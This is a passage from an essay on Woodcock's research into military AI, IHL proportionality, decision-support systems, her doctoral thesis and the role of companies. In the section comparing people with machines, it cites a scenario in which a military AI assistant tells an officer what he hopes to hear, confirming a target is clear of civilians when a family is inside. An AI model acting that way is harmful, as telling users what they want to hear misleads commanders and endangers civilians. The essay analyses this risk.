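Some lawyers have been more optimistic. In 2013, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher proposed that autonomous weapons could have conservative or adjustable limits on collateral damage. Marco Sassóli suggested in 2014 that advances in technology might make it possible to develop criteria for proportionality and program them into such weapons. Woodcock reports these proposals without answering each one. Her argument about context comes closest to a reply, because a limit set in advance does not account for later changes in a target's military value.

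That reply works less well against a very low limit. If a weapon is programmed not to fire when any civilian harm is predicted, it has no need to weigh whether the harm would be excessive. Detecting civilians reliably would be a serious difficulty, but it does not concern the meaning of "excessive". The commander would also forgo many lawful attacks. Woodcock's argument is strongest where an army wants to carry out lawful attacks that kill some civilians and to use software to determine how many deaths are allowed.

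Eric Talbot Jensen went further in 2020 and denied that the law requires human judgment. Jensen argued that states do not agree on such a requirement for selecting and engaging targets, and that legal reviews of new weapons can address problems of predictability and accountability. Woodcock does not try to refute this. She calls a general requirement of human judgment "abstract and unsettled" and asks what proportionality in particular requires. This narrows the dispute but does not end it, because Jensen could still say that the treaty prohibits excessive attacks without specifying how a commander must reach the decision. Woodcock's verdict of "not fit for purpose" is therefore more modest than a claim that the law has been broken.

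She replies more directly to Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, who called in 2022 for research comparing how well soldiers and autonomous weapons comply with IHL. She argues that the comparison wrongly equates an algorithm's output with human judgment, hides that commanders always remain responsible, and treats IHL as if only effects mattered. The point about responsibility is sound. But a family living next to a targeted warehouse has good reason to care about effects, and if software-assisted commanders killed far fewer civilians, concerns about how well they reasoned would be a weak reason to refuse the software. Woodcock acknowledges that human judgment is often flawed and says that she does not oppose rigorous testing.

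The framework that Zurek and colleagues published in February 2023, while her article was under review, is a harder case. They accept that the weighing is qualitative and that a human commander need not put either side into numbers, although a computer model must. They add that commanders probably could not explain in detail how much weight they give each additional person killed. This is a fair answer to anyone who objects that machines are opaque and assumes that people are not. But a colleague can ask a commander what facts the decision rested on, and Woodcock's demand for explanation is mostly about those facts.

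Gunneflo and Noll (2023), in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, argue that AI fits the structure of proportionality thinking particularly well, since both build on cost-benefit analysis and encourage people to quantify the world. If they are right, the software extends a tendency already present in the law, and Woodcock's account of proportionality as a qualitative practice threatened by quantification is somewhat idealised.

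### The 2022 model

Woodcock herself co-wrote the working paper on modelling proportionality less than two years before the article came out. The two works conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because her objections to correlation, training data and opacity concern machine learning. They are much weaker against an explicit formula whose inputs people can inspect.

Her other objections apply to the model. It relies on numbers for which she says there is no yardstick, and, like a neural network, it cannot value life. In the article, she neither cites the working paper nor says that she had changed her mind. She thanks Zurek and van Engers, along with other DILEMA colleagues, for their guidance and feedback. The four co-authors had raised some of these issues in the working paper, so she may have seen the article as pursuing doubts they shared.

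### Dorsey and "quantification logics"

The article's premise that such software deserved more attention soon became common. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, describes decision-support systems as "now fully integrated into contemporary armed conflicts". Lawyers including Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University have drawn on Woodcock's analysis. Dorsey's policy note *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) cites the article in five footnotes, which support statements about the structure of human-machine interaction, the automation of civilian harm estimates, the erosion of human agency and AI's inability to reason in context.

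Dorsey (2025) expanded the note into a longer article, *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*. Dorsey uses "quantification logics" to mean the translation of complex legal and ethical judgments into numerical or statistical models. The article also gives a history, which begins with the Hamlet Evaluation System. The United States used this system to measure its progress in Vietnam by scoring factors such as enemy presence and government control, based on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports.

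A later example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needs higher-level approval. Dorsey argues that this number can become an anchor, although it was never meant to define what is proportionate. A commander who knows the threshold is thirty deaths may come to see twenty as unremarkable.

Woodcock's article does not include this history. American commanders had used casualty thresholds and damage estimates for years before machine learning arrived, so the practice that software might displace was already partly numerical. Dorsey's account supports Woodcock's worry about numbers, but it also suggests that removing the software would not restore purely qualitative judgment.

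In the longer article, Dorsey borrows Woodcock's term "choice architectures" for the way a system's presentation of options influences the choice between them. Dorsey also takes up Woodcock's warning that armed forces use AI to "smooth over friction points in human judgment", and links it to commanders handing over mental work to the software. Neither phrase occurs in the *Global Society* article. They probably come from Woodcock's thesis, since the policy note had cited its fourth chapter, then unpublished, on changes in "decision-making architectures". Dorsey also credits Woodcock with the observation that people are biased without AI, but that software adds new biases and alters how they decide. That observation is much closer to the 2023 article.

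Dorsey sometimes claims more than Woodcock did. In the policy note, Dorsey describes AI as doing "deterministic data processing" that leaves no room for uncertainty, while Woodcock more accurately describes the output of these systems as probabilistic. Woodcock only mentions the loss of skill, but Dorsey adds evidence from medicine, citing a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support. The study measured the effect, though doctors examining patients do not work in combat.

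Dorsey also worked with Bo, Woodcock's 2019 co-author, on *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), which examines the reported Israeli use of such systems since 7 October 2023. They argue that the software now helps identify, select and nominate targets, and may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. Their case study moves the debate from hypothetical systems to an actual war, but it depends on what journalists and soldiers have disclosed and cannot establish what officers would have decided without the software.

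## The doctoral thesis, later work and present role, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Woodcock spoke in Tallinn at CyCon, the annual conference of NATO's cyber defence centre. The centre had sponsored the Tallinn Manual, her model for guidance on military AI. On 9 September she and Bo spoke in Seoul at REAIM, an international summit on responsible AI in the military domain. The University of Amsterdam lists their talk as "Beyond the Black Box: Unpacking Explainability in Military AI". Her 2023 article had left open how much explanation a commander needs. A less complete explanation may be more useful. For example, a commander told that the software marked the warehouse because of the lorries outside can send someone to look at them, but can do nothing with a list of the model's internal numbers.

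### Comparing people with machines

In a chapter that the Asser Institute announced in *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025), Klonowska and Woodcock criticise a common argument among supporters of military AI, that it will improve compliance with IHL because it is faster and more accurate than people. They think lawyers are misled when they ask whether AI outperforms humans, because this means treating the two as rivals for the same job and ignoring how the job changes once people work with the software.

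Unmanned aircraft, for example, removed the pilot but also changed how armed forces watch and select targets, and created new jobs for people on the ground. This example comes from *AI in the battlefield*, a Stories of Purpose The Hague web article whose writer asked the chatbot Copilot to summarise the chapter. The summary adds that neither "humans" nor "AI" is a single thing to measure. Stress and fatigue affect how well a person works, and a program may perform differently after an update, so earlier tests may reveal little about the current version.

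Speed can help or harm civilians, depending on what an army does with the time it saves. If software finds a warehouse in ten minutes instead of a day, the staff can spend the rest of the day watching the house next door or move on to forty more targets. Klonowska and Woodcock warn that faster operations may leave less time to check information and take precautions. Copilot's summary includes the stronger claim that faster, AI-driven targeting in Gaza led to more civilian casualties. To establish that, someone would have to estimate which strikes would have happened without the software.

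Accuracy also has limited legal relevance. Test results may not hold in war, and correctly identifying every rocket store does not determine whether a commander may lawfully bomb one with a family next door. Speed and accuracy are tactical goals, but IHL also requires precautions and proportionality.

The two authors write that "even a well-performing AI-enabled system" can have unintended consequences because of how people and machines interact. Their colleague Kwik has studied one such interaction, the tendency of many language models to agree with their users. In the same web article, Kwik imagines an officer who hopes a target is clear of civilians. The output of a military AI assistant confirms this, when a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. The model might have passed a test in which nobody hinted at the answer they wanted.

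Woodcock had already criticised the call for comparative research in Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* (2022), but there is still a good case for comparing machines with human soldiers. Trabucco and Heller treated compliance with IHL as an empirical question and pointed out that people also misidentify targets, as they did in Afghanistan. Anyone who calls a machine too unreliable for war should be able to say what would be more reliable, since the alternative may be a tired soldier with a poor view of the street.

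Heller defended the comparison again in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), partly in reply to Bo, who considered it conceptually problematic and called the superior accuracy of autonomous weapons a "dubious proposition". Heller predicts that combat with machines will "eventually be more ethical and more humane" than combat with soldiers. Because he says "eventually", present results can neither refute nor establish the prediction. Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons outperform people.

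Klonowska and Woodcock's objection works against comparing a program with a person, but much less well against comparing a targeting staff that has the program with one that does not. In an exercise, organisers who knew which buildings in a town held rockets and who lived next door could give both staffs the same footage. They could then count the wrong targets and record how often each staff asked for a second look. This would measure the interaction Klonowska and Woodcock care about and give Trabucco and Heller much of the evidence they want. But a short exercise could not show how years of using the software change what a staff regards as excessive harm, which is the subject of Woodcock's thesis.

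### The thesis and its framework

Woodcock completed her doctoral research in 2025 and defended her thesis, *Human-machine (learning) interactions: War and law in the AI era*, at the University of Amsterdam on 25 March 2026. The university's *Mens-machine-interacties in machine learning* lists Zwanenburg and van Engers as her supervisors and Boutin as co-supervisor. The university has embargoed the full text of the 275-page thesis until 25 March 2028. Until then, any account of its argument has to rest on the abstract, the table of contents and Woodcock's interview with the university.

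In her thesis, *Human-machine (learning) interactions*, Woodcock first describes how military staff reason about the law of targeting. They establish which facts matter in each case, apply open standards such as "excessive" using their experience and values, and sort people and objects into legal categories. In the last part, she examines how machine learning affects each of these activities when it is used to produce targets, detect civilians or analyse how civilians behave.

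Between these parts she explains her idea of human-machine (learning) interaction, in which staff and software together shape a legal judgment. She rejects what she calls the "replacement fallacy", much as she and Klonowska reject the idea that a machine simply takes over a person's task. She also finds the debate on meaningful human control too limited, and locates agency in the interaction. She writes in her abstract that commanders may keep the power to decide, but that the software still enables and constrains the "choice architectures" within which they decide.

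Woodcock explains how this happens using the concept of an affordance, which is something an object makes possible or easy for its user. A door handle, for example, affords pulling. Suppose the commander's screen shows ten suspected rocket stores, ranked by score, each with a button to approve a strike. The commander can still send a drone for a second look, but has to leave the list and telephone someone to do it, so approving a strike is easier than checking the target.

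Woodcock describes several such effects. The software frames information, so that a building with lorries outside appears as a probable rocket store. Its speed, complexity and opacity can make a decision feel seamless, with no obvious moment to stop and ask a question. It can also elicit biases, including too much trust in the output. A designer could use the same mechanism to encourage caution, for example by putting the button for a second drone flight next to the one for a strike. The framework is more useful to an engineer than a general demand for human control because it draws attention to particular system features that the engineer can change.

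Klonowska's interviews with military practitioners could help establish how strongly these features influence commanders, which is an empirical question. An exercise with two staffs could also help. Woodcock's own contribution appears to be mainly conceptual, as no chapter title in the thesis mentions interviews or experiments.

### Facts, numbers and categories

Woodcock finds that machine learning can change legal reasoning in three ways, the first of which concerns the facts. Her table of contents refers to a gap "between legal relevance and statistical meaningfulness". If most of the rocket stores in a model's training data had lorries outside, lorries are statistically meaningful to the model. They are legally relevant only if they help show what the warehouse being assessed contains, and lorries also park outside warehouses that store flour.

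The model also generalises from groups, whereas the law requires a commander to consider the circumstances at the time. A program that analyses civilian behaviour may have learned that a street is empty after dark. That prediction could be right for months and then wrong on the evening of a festival, when the street is full. People generalise too, and an officer who has seen many rocket stores may also look for lorries, but the officer probably knows about the festival.

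Numbers also enter standards that are supposed to be qualitative. Woodcock's phrase in the abstract, "logics of quantification", is close to Dorsey's. She applied this concern to proportionality in the 2023 article and extends it to mistakes and precautions in the thesis. Suppose the software gives the warehouse a score of 0.87, and the staff have become used to approving anything above 0.8. The duty to take feasible precautions requires them to consider what more they could do to check this building. The score doesn't tell them that, but they may rely on it and never consider further checks.

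The most far-reaching change is to the legal categories themselves. Developers have to label their training examples, for instance as "fighter" or "military vehicle", and Woodcock warns against confusing a model's classes with the categories of the law. In law, a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection only while taking part, but a label in a data set usually does not expire when the participation ends.

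The model then learns what is typical of each class. In the abstract, Woodcock calls the result "statistical normalisation", in which whatever is common in the data becomes the norm against which the software measures everyone. For example, if most civilians in the data are asleep at three in the morning, the software may flag a baker walking to work at that hour as a possible fighter. After hundreds of similar flags, intelligence staff may start to regard walking at night as a sign of membership in an armed group. The University of Amsterdam introduces its interview with Woodcock with a related example, in which AI is more likely to identify a middle-aged man on a road as a target than a woman on the same road.

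A traditional lawyer could reply that the baker remains a civilian and that the staff have made a mistake. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supports this reply, because under it later practice counts towards a treaty's interpretation if it establishes the agreement of the parties. Armies keep most of their targeting secret, so other states can hardly agree to a new meaning of "civilian" that they have never seen. Woodcock's claim that software generates "new legal meaning" is therefore hard to defend if it refers to the binding content of the treaty. It is much more plausible if it refers to the working law on which the baker's life depends, meaning what a particular army's staff and legal advisers accept as a good argument for a strike.

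### Reasonable mistakes and room to hesitate

A commander who bombs a warehouse and finds only flour may still have acted lawfully, if the decision was reasonable and the commander used the information reasonably available. Woodcock worries that machine learning makes this allowance for mistakes much larger. Such systems normally produce some errors, and because they are opaque, a commander cannot foresee which outputs will be wrong. If lawyers judge each error separately, they will usually find that the commander could not have foreseen it. A long series of deaths with the same cause could then be treated as a series of reasonable mistakes.

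A hypothetical example, which is not Woodcock's, shows how large the problem can be. Suppose a town has 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters. Software catches 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians:

- 90% of 100 fighters = 90 people
- 5% of 9,900 civilians = 495 people

The software flags 585 people, about 85% of them civilians. Yet it has classified 9,495 of the 10,000 people correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. A program that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate, because nearly everyone in the town is a civilian.

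The example also suggests a limit to Woodcock's worry. The commander cannot know which of the 585 are civilians, but anyone with the two error rates and a rough count of the fighters can calculate before the first strike that most are civilians. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A flag that is wrong more than four times out of five leaves substantial doubt, and a commander who attacked on the flag alone would struggle to defend the mistake as reasonable.

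That answer works only if the army knows the error rates. The 5% rate comes from a test, but the rate in the town may be 10%, and perhaps nobody knows how many fighters are there. A commander who has never seen the error rates can more easily claim that an error was unforeseeable, which gives the army an incentive not to measure them. To avoid this, the law would have to judge the decision to adopt and keep using the software, as well as each strike. Woodcock calls for checks and balances that make commanders aware of their systems' risks, and devotes part of the thesis to verification as a remedy for uncritical reliance on those systems.

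Verification could help a great deal. Suppose analysts check all 585 people against drone footage, correctly keeping 90% of the fighters and wrongly keeping 5% of the civilians. That leaves 81 fighters and about 25 civilians. But this assumes that the analysts' mistakes are independent of the software's. An analyst who knows that the software has flagged the baker may mistake a bread peel for a weapon. Checking everyone would take more than 97 hours at ten minutes per person, or just over three hours at twenty seconds per person.

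Woodcock asks armed forces to preserve "space to hesitate". She told the University of Amsterdam that a decision about people's lives needs room for knowledge, experience, intuition and values, and that the speed of AI can remove that room. She accepts that armies now collect more information than people can process unaided, so she does not suggest that they return to working without software.

Hesitation can also cause harm, because someone may fire the rockets from the warehouse at another town while the commander hesitates. Extra time is of little use to a commander whose only source of information is the software. People's intuitions may also contain the same prejudices that the software learned from earlier strikes. Woodcock acknowledges that mistakes were already common, but argues that AI reproduces them systematically and in a form that is hard to contest. Her proposal seems most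 useful where an attack can wait and the staff have some independent way of finding out who is in the building.

### Companies and investigators

Woodcock is now a researcher at the Asser Institute, in its strand on Disruptive Technologies in Peace and Security, and at the University of Amsterdam. An older Asser Institute profile still describes her as a PhD researcher. According to the Asser Institute's *Who builds the war machine?*, published on 12 November 2026, she also manages the editing of the *Netherlands Yearbook of International Law* and holds a fellowship at the Amsterdam Center for Criminal Justice.

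Her recent research deals with the companies that build military AI, a subject she had raised in her 2021 post on human rights. At the European Society of International Law conference in Berlin in September 2025, she argued that if software shapes a commander's legal reasoning, so do the people who design the software. The Asser Institute (2025) reports that her argument covered small firms and venture capital as well as the large technology companies.

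She argues that companies exert this influence partly through design. Their engineers choose the data, decide how to label a vehicle or a member of a militant group, and define what counts as accurate performance. These seemingly technical decisions can affect how a commander views a program. In the example of the town, a company could describe the same program as 95% accurate or report that 85% of the people it flags are civilians, and the two figures would give the commander very different impressions. Companies also influence how people talk about military AI. Woodcock says that when companies advertise that it makes armed forces better and faster, people imagine that it can also make them more lawful.

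She concludes that lawyers should take industry seriously as an actor in the reconstruction of international law. Companies are actors in the sense that they influence how others apply the law, but they have no authority to make it. A label chosen by an engineer affects a legal judgment only if an army buys the product and its staff rely on it. Armies can demand different labels or refuse to buy, but they are less able to do so when they lack the expertise to judge the product.

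Laura Bruun and Bo describe that dependence in *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), a commentary for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Suppliers must constantly monitor and update many AI products while an army is using them, and may also need to advise an army that lacks enough technical knowledge. Bruun and Bo ask how IHL applies to these companies, including when their staff and property become lawful targets. The question became urgent in 2026, when Iran struck Amazon Web Services data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Woodcock asks instead how companies affect the way armies apply IHL.

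She also wrote about industry for a military readership in "Industry Development of Military AI" (2026), an article in a special issue of the *Australian Army Journal*. It is about how to put IHL into practice throughout a system's life, from development to use. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* presents the issue as an Australian Army perspective. Dorsey was one of the issue's editors, and Trabucco also contributed. The Asser Institute, the University of Amsterdam and PAX scheduled a public panel on the subject for 1 December 2026 in Amsterdam, with Woodcock among the speakers.

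Woodcock's newer work concerns what happens after an attack. In June 2026 she took part in a workshop in Geneva held by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. On 3 September she gave a talk in Lisbon on AI and fact-finding in investigations of armed conflict, and joined a roundtable on how people and technology together construct legal facts in war. Her earlier work suggests how AI could mislead such investigations. Investigators of the warehouse strike, for example, might use software to sort thousands of videos from the town. If the sorting software learned from the same labels as the targeting software, it could misclassify the same people as fighters, and the investigation would appear to confirm the original mistake.

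In the biographical note to *Human-machine (learning) interactions*, Woodcock lists forthcoming work in a Routledge handbook on AI, law and society and in a research handbook on war crimes. Her work in the second returns to the subject of her first post with Bo, in 2019.
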